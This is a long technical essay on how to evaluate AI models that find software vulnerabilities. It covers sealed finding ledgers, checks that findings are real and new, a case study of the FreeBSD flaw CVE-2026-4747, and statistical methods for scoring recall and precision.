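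After a success, the operators stop other runs, reproduce the attack, look for faults in the test and contact the vendor. They may withhold the result until the vendor has had time to respond. During that time, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI has found nothing or the operators are withholding a success. If the operators published a timestamped commitment to every result, including the failures, outsiders could later check when a success occurred.

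### Slow answers

The sealed-finding protocol depends on maintainers, and many are slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported. The unfixed findings may still be correct. Most of the reports were less than six months old, since the total on 22 May was only 1,596. An evaluator who counted only fixes would therefore give the model a very low score in the first year.

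Some real flaws never get fixed. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Q430PMKE · linux-sctp* (2026) concerns a low-severity flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. Trail of Bits confirmed that the flaw was real, but the maintainer declined to fix it. Evaluators should therefore score whether a finding is real and record separately whether anyone fixed it. If a maintainer has not answered by a date set in the registration, two outside experts can decide whether the finding is real.

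Checking also takes human time, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check, report and fix flaws. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace so far. Since then, the gap between the number of candidates and the number of reports has grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900, though many candidates may not be real flaws.

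A sealed list lets an evaluator check a random sample of findings instead of all of them. After publishing the root, the evaluator selects the sample using a public source of randomness that nobody could have predicted. Checking 100 findings estimates the share that are real to within about 10 percentage points. The evaluator still has to look through the rest for anything that seems dangerous and report it, but those findings do not affect the estimate.

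The remaining delay comes from disclosure. Anthropic logged the two dnsmasq flaws on 8 April and published the sealed texts on 17 August, 131 days later. Few people will still use the model when it gets its final score after two years, but that score can show how far to trust the early ones. If the share of findings confirmed after six months predicts the share confirmed after two years, evaluators in later rounds can rely on the six-month score, which arrives when the model is more likely to still be in use.

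## How to certify that a finding is real and new

A timestamped seal shows what a model reported and when, but the report may still be wrong, or someone may have described the same flaw earlier. An evaluator has to check for these two problems separately, because a real flaw may not be new. Anthropic, for example, counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms it, even if someone else had already reported it.

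### Checking that the flaw is real

The share of reports that hold up ranges from about 5% for those curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite.

The evaluator should first have someone other than the finder run the proof of concept on a fresh machine, against an unmodified release of the software, and record how many attempts worked. A flaw that depends on timing may appear in only one run out of ten, so without this count, a reader who sees no crash on the first try might wrongly conclude that the flaw isn't real.

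For memory errors, a sanitizer can then confirm that the program accessed memory it should not have. Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinations, and all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox from an earlier model, Opus 4.6, proved real. However, a real bug is not always a vulnerability. A sanitizer will also report an error if a test program calls an internal function with values the rest of the software would never pass to it. For logic flaws, which a sanitizer does not detect, the evaluator has to demonstrate the forbidden result and cite the rule that forbids it.

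The evaluator should also check that an attacker can reach the flaw when people use the software in a supported way. The proof of concept should send its input as an attacker would, through a network connection or a file, and not through a test harness. If the attack needs an unusual setting or an optional module, the evaluator should record that. Anthropic's reviewers accept some findings as real even though the maintainers are unlikely to fix them because the flawed code is hard to reach or the project doesn't promise to prevent that kind of attack.

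Finally, a person who knows the software should read the report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recounts that Mythos reported five findings in curl, and that after review three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

Reviewers also judge severity, and their answers depend on who they are.

| Reviewers | Findings reviewed | Result |
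| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors hired by Anthropic, by April 2026 | 198 reports | 89% received the same severity as Claude had given, 98% were within one level |
| Mostly six outside firms, by May 2026 | 1,752 that Claude had rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, 62.4% were real and high or critical |
| Maintainers, about five months after April | Those with ratings from both Claude and the maintainer | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

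The May figures come from Anthropic and the maintainers' ratings from Garrity. The groups of findings differ, so the table does not show that the model's judgement got worse. Maintainers know how people use their software, which may make their ratings more realistic, but they may also prefer to see flaws in it as minor. The 89% shows that experts who read the model's reports mostly agreed with its severity ratings, though some may have deferred to the model if they saw its ratings first. It does not measure how many findings were real or new. Because the model, the reviewer and the maintainer may rate the same flaw differently, a certificate should give their severity ratings separately.

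### Four standards of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and people who argue about whether an AI discovered something often have different meanings in mind.

| Standard | What the evaluator has to establish | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpublished | No public text described this flaw or its fix in this software before the model's run ended | A prior-art search |
| Unknown to the maintainers | The maintainers had not heard of the flaw when the report arrived | The maintainers' answer |
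| No close relative | Nobody had published the same mistake in copied or closely similar code | A search of forks and sibling projects |
| New class | Nobody had published this kind of mistake in any software | Experts' judgement |

A finding can meet one standard and fail another. A privately reported flaw is unpublished, but the maintainers know about it. If a user posted the crash on a forum that the maintainers never read, the flaw is published but unknown to them. New classes of flaw are very rare. One example is Spectre, published in 2018, which showed that processors can leak secrets through work they do in advance and then discard.

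All four standards require a rule for deciding when two descriptions concern the same flaw. In HoF-Bench, Simecek and colleagues count a match only if the code path, root cause, attack condition and impact are all the same. Two reports that name the same file may still describe different flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models files in which Mythos had found flaws and asked the models to find the same flaws. Two were in the same 3,684-line file of the video software FFmpeg. In one run, GPT-5.5 looked for the first but found the second, which David and Gervais rightly recorded as a real flaw but not as a match.

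CVE numbers don't solve the problem, because one finding can have several. Anthropic's dashboard lists a single FreeBSD finding under both CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. Counting duplicates as separate findings is also a common error. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of its own earlier entries.

### A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD

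CVE-2026-4747 is a good test case for these standards because people have argued about it in detail. The flaw is in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system often used on servers. The code that checks signed requests to FreeBSD's file server copies part of an incoming message into a 128-byte buffer without making sure it fits, and an attacker can use the overflow to take control of the machine.

There is strong evidence that the flaw is real. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* reproduces the report that the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent to FreeBSD. In it, he says that he used a language model to find the bug, validated it himself and repeated the whole attack on a fresh machine. He tested it on an unmodified release. FreeBSD acknowledged the report on 19 March 2026, the day he sent it, and published fixes for all supported versions a week later.

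The flaw is reachable, but according to the advisory from FreeBSD (2026), only in kernels that have loaded a module called kgssapi.ko, which Carlini's report describes as non-standard. The advisory says in one paragraph that the attacker does not have to log in first, but refers in the next to an "authenticated user". In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who committed the fix, wrote that an unauthenticated user could exploit the flaw. Carlini wrote the same, so "authenticated" is probably a slip. A certificate should state the attack condition once, and the maintainers should confirm it.

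The finding meets two of the four standards for novelty, because nobody in the dispute has produced an earlier public report of the flaw in FreeBSD and the maintainers had shipped the code since 2008 without noticing the problem. It fails the other two because the flaw closely resembles another one and belongs to one of the oldest known classes, the buffer overflow, which the Morris worm exploited in 1988.

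#### Discovery or retrieval

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's training data cannot include a description of a zero-day, so finding one must be a genuine discovery.

The security firm Rival Security says that MIT Kerberos, a widely used login system, contained code nearly identical to FreeBSD's, and that its developers fixed the flaw in 2007 as CVE-2007-3999. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), both versions descend from code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed its copy, and a year later FreeBSD imported the code without the fix. flyingpenguin concludes that Mythos had the 2007 fix in its training data and that its discovery "was actually just retrieval".

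Rival Security's objection exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument. The model cannot have read that FreeBSD had this flaw, but it may well have read that Kerberos did and seen the correct code. FreeBSD's developers had accidentally created a ported vulnerability, as defined earlier, and the original was public long before the model's training cutoff.

Calling the result retrieval goes too far, though. Even if the model remembered the Kerberos fix, it still had to recognise the same mistake in another project, a connection FreeBSD's developers had not made in 17 years. It may also have found the flaw without remembering the fix, because a copy into a small buffer without a length check is among the easiest flaws to see once somebody looks at the right function. flyingpenguin reports that all eight open-weight models AISLE tested detected it. In David and Gervais's experiment, three models identified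 this flaw in 4 of 9 attempts and the other five flaws in 2 of 45. These results could mean that the flaw is easy to spot or that the models remembered the Kerberos fix.

The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Carlini's report dates the flaw to FreeBSD's 2008 code and doesn't mention CVE-2007-3999. He also wrote that he felt uneasy because "this feels like something that would have been caught", and someone had in fact caught it in Kerberos. The omission and the remark suggest that neither he nor the model had identified the connection when he sent the report, but they don't rule out that the model drew on memory. The full transcript of the run, checked with the tests for memorization described earlier, would be better evidence.

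#### Harm without originality

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a mistake is original or copied. An attacker who takes over a file server does as much damage either way. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that most people who find and exploit new vulnerabilities also reuse known kinds. Copied code is common, so a model that could only recognise old mistakes in new places would still be dangerous, and also useful to defenders.

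Evaluators should choose the standard that matches their claim. To show that a model can find flaws that threaten users today, they need a reachable flaw that the maintainers did not know about. CVE-2026-4747 meets this standard on systems that load the module. To show that a model can work out a flaw without help from a published example, they must also show that no closely related flaw had already been published. CVE-2026-4747 is weak evidence for this claim. To show that a model has invented a new kind of attack, they need a flaw of a new class, and CVE-2026-4747 belongs to a known one.

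### The argument over which Claude found it

FreeBSD and the CVE record, as GCVE (2026) reproduces it, both credit the flaw to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". At the time, "Claude" could have meant Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, or Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February but did not announce until 7 April.

flyingpenguin originally stated that Opus 4.6 had found the flaw and that Anthropic had credited a newer model with an older one's work. Carlini then wrote to the blog to say that he had used Mythos Preview, and on 21 April flyingpenguin corrected the post. By then a different error was circulating. grahamperrin, in *AI*, a forum thread, traces how a newsletter attributed an exploit to Carlini that the security company Calif had built with Claude after FreeBSD's advisory came out. The Register, a technology news site, then relied on the newsletter.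 Another participant in the thread used a commit that Anthropic had named in April to correct a similar mistake about a Linux flaw.

Naming the AI model in the original report would have prevented most of this. In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, cracauer@ also could not tell which model Carlini had used from the credits on two later FreeBSD flaws. A user in the same thread quotes Colin Percival, FreeBSD's release engineering lead, asking people to report whether they used AI, and preferably which model, so that projects can follow what the models can do. Few people do this. According to Lbath and colleagues, no more than 2.8% of new CVE records in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder.

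A product name may still be too vague. David and Gervais report results for "Claude Opus 4.7", but the identifier they list is claude-opus-4-20250514, which looks like the original Opus 4 of May 2025. Either the name or the identifier must be wrong, so readers cannot tell whether the results are for a current model.

The same dispute shows why a certificate has to describe what help people gave. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos found and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously", with nobody involved after the initial request. In a second email to flyingpenguin, Carlini explained that he had written the program that directs the model's search, built a FreeBSD test system, replaced Linux with FreeBSD in his set-up and started the run. Mythos found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then started Mythos again in a second set-up designed for writing exploits.

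These accounts are compatible, but many readers of the first would not have guessed the second. flyingpenguin writes that a person pointed the model at the code containing the flaw. But Carlini's email, as the blog summarises it, mentions only the choice of FreeBSD, and Anthropic's post describes a search through hundreds of files. Choosing an operating system is a much smaller hint than choosing a component. Including the prompt and the list of files in the record would settle how large the hint was.

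### Searching for prior art

A prior-art search can never prove that no earlier description exists. It can show that a named person looked in certain places on a certain date and found nothing. This procedure covers the places where earlier descriptions are most likely to be:

1. Write down the names of the affected files and functions, the error message, and the commit that introduced the flaw.
2. Search the vulnerability catalogues, including those that individual projects and vendors run.
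3. Search the project's bug tracker, with closed reports and automatically posted crashes. Use the names and error messages from step 1.
4. Search mailing lists, code reviews and forums.
5. Read every later change to the affected code, in all branches, and look for fixes that do not mention security.
6. Find out where the code came from and who copied it. Compare the target with each copy, and look for checks that the target lacks.
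7. Search conference talks, papers, blogs and public collections of exploits.
8. Ask the maintainers whether anyone has already reported the flaw, and on what date.
9. Record the date, the searcher, the places searched, the exact queries and the results.

Carlini did part of step 5 for FreeBSD. He traced the flaw to its original commit and confirmed that the faulty buffer was still present in five branches. Step 6 would probably have turned up the Kerberos flaw, since the function MIT repaired, svcauth_gss_validate, has a similar name to FreeBSD's svc_rpc_gss_validate. The search should also cover software that copied the target, because its developers might publish a flaw first. MidnightBSD, which descends from FreeBSD, published the FreeBSD flaw as *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026) on the same day that FreeBSD did.

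The search can leak the finding. Anyone who types a vulnerable function's name and the word "overflow" into a public search engine, or asks a commercial AI model about the flaw, tells another company where to look. For unfixed flaws, the searcher should download the catalogues, mailing lists and repositories and search them offline. Step 8 can wait until the finder reports the flaw.

An AI model can do much of the reading in a search for prior art, but the evaluator should test it first. For example, the evaluator can mix in twenty flaws, such as CVE-2026-4747, that are known to be related to earlier ones, without telling the model which they are. If the model finds the earlier description for only sixteen, its search misses about a fifth of the prior art, and the evaluator should publish that figure with the results.

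### When several people find the same flaw

Even a thorough search cannot reveal what other people know but have not published. Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people find the same vulnerability. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including many in Chrome and Firefox, and estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are found independently by at least two parties within a year. In the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of zero-days and, as quoted by Lbath and colleagues, estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws each year.

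The two estimates concern different flaws. People who keep a zero-day for their own use will prefer one that others are unlikely to find, while bug trackers also contain flaws that are easy to find. If flaws are rediscovered at a constant rate, others will find about 1.4% of them during a 90-day embargo by RAND's estimate, and 4% to 5% by the higher estimate.

Reports from 2026 suggest these rates are now much too low for flaws that AI can find. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that the project receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, sees independent groups using language models to find and report the same issue during its embargo. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux,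 complains of enormous duplication caused by different people using the same tools. Lbath and colleagues add that in October three parties reported one PHP flaw within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

None of this evidence gives an annual rate that can replace the old ones. Bagnall's figure of a third is a rough impression from one project and doesn't cover a set period, and maintainers are more likely to write about duplicates when there are many of them. Garrity also counts 18 possible rediscoveries in Anthropic's ledger, which are flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though some of the ledger's dates are unreliable. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed at the time of the count.

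Duplicates can be common even if a model rarely finds a particular flaw. In HoF-Bench, a model that found a flaw usually found it in only some of four identical runs. But if one run has a 5% chance of finding a flaw and fifty other people each run the same model once, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

If someone else later finds the same flaw, that is good evidence that it is real, and the original finding still counts as new. Bagnall remarks that Samba's invalid reports have so far all been "invalid in their own ways", so two people who describe the same flaw are probably right. An earlier private report means that the maintainers already knew about the flaw, but the model may still have found it without help, because it had no access to the report. The certificate should therefore give the date the model finished and the date the maintainers first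 heard about the flaw from anyone.

### Checking a sample

A careful search for earlier descriptions of a finding may take hours, so an evaluator with thousands of findings has to check a random sample. Suppose the evaluator checks 60 and finds no earlier description of any. If a share p of all the findings were already known, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the findings were already known.

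A single known flaw among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%. To bring the limit below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 findings with no known flaws. These limits assume that the search detects every earlier description. If it misses a fifth of them, the 4.9% limit rises to about 6.1% (4.9 / 0.8).

The evaluator has to draw the sample from the complete sealed list, not from the findings that a company chooses to publicise. The evaluator should also report the results for each standard of novelty separately. For example, it might turn out that none of 60 flaws had been published for that software, but that 20 of them closely resembled flaws in other software.

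### A model certificate

A certificate combines these checks for one finding. The sealed records in Anthropic's ledger are a useful starting point, but they have no fields for the model, the prompt, the tools, the human help or a prior-art search. The right-hand column below shows a fuller certificate for CVE-2026-4747, filled in from the sources discussed here.

| Entry | What to record | CVE-2026-4747 |
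| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Exact version and commit | FreeBSD 14.4-RELEASE; the sealed record has no commit |
| Flaw | Code path, root cause, attack condition, impact | Copy without a length check in svc_rpc_gss_validate; an attacker on the network can take over the machine |
| Proof | What the proof of concept does, who ran it, how often it worked | Crash and full attack, repeated by Carlini; no success rate |
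| Reachability | Settings the attack needs | kgssapi.ko must be loaded |
| Severity | Ratings by model, reviewer and maintainer | High from Claude and FreeBSD; no outside firm |
| Model | Exact identifier and settings | Mythos Preview, according to Carlini; no exact identifier |
| Prompt and tools | Full prompt, search program, network access | Summary only; no internet access |
| Effort | Number of runs, time and cost | Several hours; no number of runs or cost |
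| Human help | Every choice a person made before and during the run | Carlini chose FreeBSD, built the test system and adapted the search program |
| Dates | End of run, sealing, first report by anyone, publication | Reported 19 March, published 26 March; the ledger dates the discovery to 20 March, after the report |
| Unpublished | Yes, no or undecided | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| Unknown to the maintainers | Same | Yes |
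| No close relative | Same | No: CVE-2007-3999 in MIT Kerberos |
| New class | Same | No |
| Prior-art search | Searcher, date, places, queries, share of test cases missed | None in the ledger |
| Signatures | Names, employers and any interest in the result | Anthropic found and checked the flaw; FreeBSD confirmed it by fixing it |

At least one signer of the certificate should work for neither the model's developer nor the evaluator. If someone later finds an earlier description of the vulnerability, the signers should issue a corrected certificate and keep the old one public, so that readers can see how often certificates are wrong.

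## Scoring when nobody knows how many vulnerabilities exist

A certificate covers a single finding. To compare models, an evaluator has to turn hundreds of findings into a score, usually recall and precision. If a model reports T real flaws and F false ones, and misses M, then

recall = T / (T + M)

precision = T / (T + F)

Unlike CASP's organisers, an evaluator who uses real software does not know M. F is also uncertain, because an unlisted finding may be a false alarm or a real discovery. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its tool's findings matched no file labelled as vulnerable. The paper attributes this to both incomplete labels and over-reporting, so the tool's file-level precision could be anywhere from about 75% to 100%.

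### Scoring against a known list

The simplest remedy is to ignore findings outside the answer key and report only recall on the flaws in it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, using 265 real code changes, each tied to one known vulnerability in Firefox, V8, OpenSSL or one of six other projects. The agent gets the change, its commit message and the repository, but no description of the flaw. A language model judges the findings and credits only those that explain the cause. Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws.

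Such a score depends heavily on what the judge accepts. Yang and colleagues also ran the agents on repaired versions of the same changes. If the judge had credited any finding in the right file, the agents would have been credited with finding the flaw in 74.9% of the runs on repaired code. Under the stricter rule, the agents got credit in 63.3% of the runs on the flawed code.

Matching by line number is stricter than matching by file, but a model can still score by luck. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of software for self-driving cars, counts a finding as correct if it is within 10 lines of a known flaw. A tool that reported 20 random lines in a 1,000-line file would have about a 35% chance of matching any given flaw. The study therefore compares each tool's actual recall with the recall it would get from the volume of its reports alone.

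Even with a perfect judge, the answer key reflects the people and tools that made it. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) uses vulnerabilities found through bug bounties, by hired testers and by a company's own engineers, and warns that each source favours certain kinds of vulnerability. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) is an extreme case because the security company Snyk used its own code scanner to write the key, so the scanner scores 100% in every category. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the listed SQL injections but none of the listed insecure connections. It may have missed real flaws, or the scanner may flag connections that a human reviewer would accept.

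On a test scored against an answer key, a model that finds ten new flaws but none of the listed ones scores zero, while one that reports everything suspicious scores well. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside Defending Code, Anthropic's program for directing security reviews, recall on the 260 changes it completed rose from 73.8% to 81.5%, but the average number of findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4. With the program, the model found six flaws that no model had found without it, and each of those six reports contained 14 to 32 findings. Evaluators who score against a key should therefore limit the number of findings and publish the average number alongside recall.

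### Precision in files that have gone quiet

To measure precision, someone has to decide whether each unlisted finding is real. The most direct way is to check a random sample. Outside firms confirmed about nine in ten of the Mythos Preview candidates they reviewed, but those were mostly candidates that Claude had rated high or critical, not a random sample. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, nobody outside Anthropic had looked at another 21,119 candidates by 22 May 2026, and the share of real flaws among those may be quite different.

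depthfirst tries to avoid most of the reviewing in dfbench by judging unlisted findings only in places where an unlisted flaw is unlikely. It measures recall on all 253 examples and precision on 27 of them. For those 27, it looks for a file in which somebody reported and fixed a vulnerability, in a project with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity). If nobody reports another flaw there for nine months and the file does not change, depthfirst assumes that the known flaws were the only ones. The agent gets the version from before the fix, so it cannot score well by reporting nothing. Any other finding in that file counts as false, and findings in other files do not count at all.

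#### The survival estimate

To choose the nine months, depthfirst collected 11,965 vulnerabilities from public records, no two from the same project, and followed each affected file from the day of the fix. In 425 cases, somebody later reported another flaw that had already been in the file on that day, judging by when the faulty lines entered the code. Because some files were followed for a much shorter time than others, depthfirst used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that calculates at each point in time how many of the cases still under observation have an event. The result is S(t), the share of files with no new report after t days.

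Let π be the share of files that contained a second flaw at the start. The files without one, a share of 1 − π, all stay quiet. The chance that a file still hides a flaw after t quiet days is therefore

r(t) = 1 − (1 − π) / S(t)

Nobody can measure π, so depthfirst sets it at 0.1 and argues that any value would show the same trend. That is true, but the estimated remaining risk depends almost entirely on π, because nine months without a new report rule out only the flaws that somebody would have reported by then. Suppose that 5% of files get a new report within nine months, so that S is 0.95. Of the files without a new report, about 5% still contain a flaw if π is 0.1, 16% if it is 0.2, and 26% if it is 0.3.

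The calculation also assumes that popular and obscure projects start with the same risk, and that people find flaws at the same rate every year. depthfirst acknowledges that the second assumption can be challenged. AI tools now search code much harder than anyone did in 2024, so a quiet period in 2024 is weaker evidence of low risk than one in 2026. Nine months may also be too short, since depthfirst estimates that the risk in projects with at least 20,000 stars falls below 2% only after about 500 quiet days.

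#### The human check

A manual review provides better evidence for the method. For the first few agent runs, a security researcher examined every finding that was not in the key, traced the attack path, and checked it against the project's documentation and security policy. Correcting the key changed the measured precision by less than 5%, and further rounds turned up no new real flaws. This suggests that few findings in these files were real flaws missing from the key, at least among the flaws that current agents report.

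depthfirst ranks its own model in the same benchmark, so an outsider should repeat the review. The sample is also small. If each of the 27 examples counts as one observation, a measured precision of 50% has a margin of about 19 points either way. And every file in the sample contained a real flaw, which most files in a program do not, so precision over a whole program is probably lower.

Even so, dfbench shows why precision and recall should be reported together. Models with higher recall had lower precision, mainly because they reported more problems. GPT-5.6 Sol kept returning to uncertain parts of the code and reported many problems that a human expert would not, while Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas.

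### What counts as one flaw

Before counting vulnerabilities, an evaluator has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), a study by Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, shows how much the results depend on such rules. It compares two tools that Google runs on new code in V8: Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep, which uses a language model to review new commits daily and write proofs of concept. The comparison covers reports they filed from April to September 2026.

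| Reports counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 441 | 316 |
| Only those filed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Only vulnerabilities with a fix, without duplicates and intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

The leader changes twice. The first change happens because many of Big Sleep's early reports were about configuration problems with little effect on security. Duplicates are one reason for the second. In May, Google's automatic testing service filed a Fuzzilli crash as a new bug and closed it the same day, when the crash stopped happening. The crash was most likely a second symptom of a bug that developers had just fixed, but the two crashes looked slightly different and the service did not connect them.

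A practical rule is to count two reports as one flaw if the same minimal fix removes both. Once a fix exists, the evaluator can test this by running both proofs of concept on the repaired program. If the developer repaired several unrelated mistakes in one commit, a human has to judge whether the reports describe the same flaw. For attacks that pass through several components, dfbench counts the whole chain once.

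### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, then the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. With n₁ flaws on one list, n₂ on another and m on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Software engineers have long applied this method to inspections, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies it to references inside a computer-checked proof, mentions an early study of 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. The true number is usually unknown, so people rarely find out how good the estimate was. For small numbers, the paper uses a corrected version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

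#### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli

Groß reports that the specific bugs the tools found overlapped by 25%, which he says probably understates the true overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a flaw after the first tool reports it, so the other tool can't find it. He therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%.

When two lists contain 45 and 37 flaws, the estimated total depends on whether their percentage overlap is a share of all the distinct flaws, of the shorter list or of the longer one.

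| The overlap is a share of | N at 25% overlap | N at 60% overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All distinct flaws | 102 | 54 |
| The shorter list (37) | 180 | 75 |
| The longer list (45) | 148 | 62 |

The 60% comes from a different set of flaws, so the right-hand column only shows how sensitive the formula is. The two tools together would have missed between 36 and 107 flaws at 25%, and between 3 and 15 at 60%. Anyone who publishes an overlap should therefore also publish m and both lists.

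Random error adds to this. With nine shared flaws, about a quarter of the shorter list, the corrected formula gives an estimated total of 174, with a 95% range from about 95 to 250.

#### When the lists are not independent

The formula also assumes that a flaw on one list is as likely as any other flaw to be on the second. A fuzzer and a language model probably break this assumption, because they are good at finding different kinds of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 of them easy for fuzzers and 50 easy for models, and each tool finds 60% of its easy half and 10% of the other. Each tool finds 35 flaws, including 6 that both find, so the formula gives an estimate of 204, about twice the true number.

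Two similar models make the opposite error. The results of Yang and colleagues allow a check, because the number of listed flaws is known.

| Two lists compared | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 208 | 265 |
| Opus 5.5 with and without Defending Code | 212 and 192 | 181 | 225 | 260 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with and without Codex Security | 126 and 148 | 117 | 159 | 265 |

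All three estimates are 13% to 40% too low. These are hard cases for the formula because each pair shares a model or a developer. But an evaluator testing two AI models on a new program would not know to what extent the models miss the same vulnerabilities.

False findings raise the estimate, because two models seldom make the same mistake. If one list is complete and correct and half of the other is real, the estimate is twice the true total. If half of each list is false and the false findings never match, the estimate is four times the true total. The evaluator should therefore check the findings before counting the overlap.

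#### Three models and 121 issues

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms, and findings about documented behaviour or code that an attacker cannot reach. Of these issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and 1 by all three.

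With more than two lists, an evaluator can use Chao2, an estimator that the ecologist Anne Chao developed for counting species. It relies on the rarest finds. If most flaws on the lists appear only once, there are probably many more that appear on none. With D distinct flaws, k lists, Q₁ flaws found once and Q₂ found twice,

N = D + ((k − 1) / k) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

For Echo's figures this is 121 + (2/3) × 10,000/40, or about 288. *STADS* (2018), which brought such estimators to software testing, gives an approximate form without the factor (k − 1)/k. Dropping the factor makes little difference with hundreds of lists, but with three it would raise the estimate to 371.

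Neither number is a reliable count of vulnerabilities. Echo's 121 are potential issues, and Mitchell mentions proof-of-concept tests only for the 55 that the models had rated high or critical. False issues will mostly be among the 100 found by only one model, and the formula squares that number. If half of those 100 were false, the estimate would fall to about 113, which is lower than the 121 Echo started with.

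The models may also differ less than the figures suggest. Snyk points out that a language model, unlike a traditional code scanner, can give different results when it reviews the same code twice. Echo would have to compare repeated runs of each model to separate differences between models from differences between runs.

Shared blind spots, by contrast, make the estimate too low. *STADS* notes that Chao2 gives a lower bound, which is accurate only if the species nobody has seen are about as easy to detect as those seen once. In the test by Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.05. An over-strict judge may account for some of the 23, but no estimator can count flaws that no current model can recognise, because they would not appear in any model's list.

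An overlap estimate is therefore best read as a rough number of flaws that these particular methods could find. Fortunately, an evaluator who only wants to compare two models does not need it. On the same targets, both models' recall has the same unknown denominator, so

recall of A / recall of B = T_A / T_B

If system A finds 60 confirmed flaws in a program and system B finds 40, A's recall is one and a half times B's, whether the program has 100 flaws or 1,000. The total matters only for claims about how many flaws remain to be found.

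### Severity, budgets and repeated runs

In a simple count of confirmed flaws, a crash in an optional tool counts as much as a remote takeover. Weighting flaws by severity distinguishes them, but the choice of weights then decides much of the result. Severity ratings can also differ widely. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour. After testing the issue, Echo rated it low. People who do not know which model reported each flaw should assign the ratings, so that a model cannot raise its score by overrating its own findings. Publishing the number of confirmed flaws at each severity level is safer than publishing a weighted sum, because readers can then apply their own weights.

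The balance between precision and recall involves the same kind of choice. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for code scanners, describes how researchers mostly use F1, which weights the two equally, while one earlier test used F2, which favours recall. Both are cases of

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose a cautious model has a precision of 90% and a recall of 40%, and a thorough one has 40% and 70%. The cautious model wins on F1, by 0.55 to 0.51, and the thorough one wins on F2, by 0.61 to 0.45. MatterSec Labs' *The best model depends on who is asking* goes further and weights 35 measures differently for each of five roles in a company. One model's score varies by up to 31 points between roles, on the same data.

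Evaluators need to take the same care with budgets. Echo used the same search program for all three models, but the search cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. Mythos found the most issues that passed validation, but for the price of its search, Echo could have run GLM-5.3 thirteen times. An evaluator can give each model the same amount of money or time, and should ideally publish the score at several budgets.

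The software surrounding a model matters about as much as the choice among leading models. Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, while Codex Security, OpenAI's review plugin, lowered GPT-5.6 sol's by 8.3 points. A comparison of models should therefore use the same surrounding software for all of them. If each developer instead chooses its own in advance, the result should be described as a comparison of complete systems.

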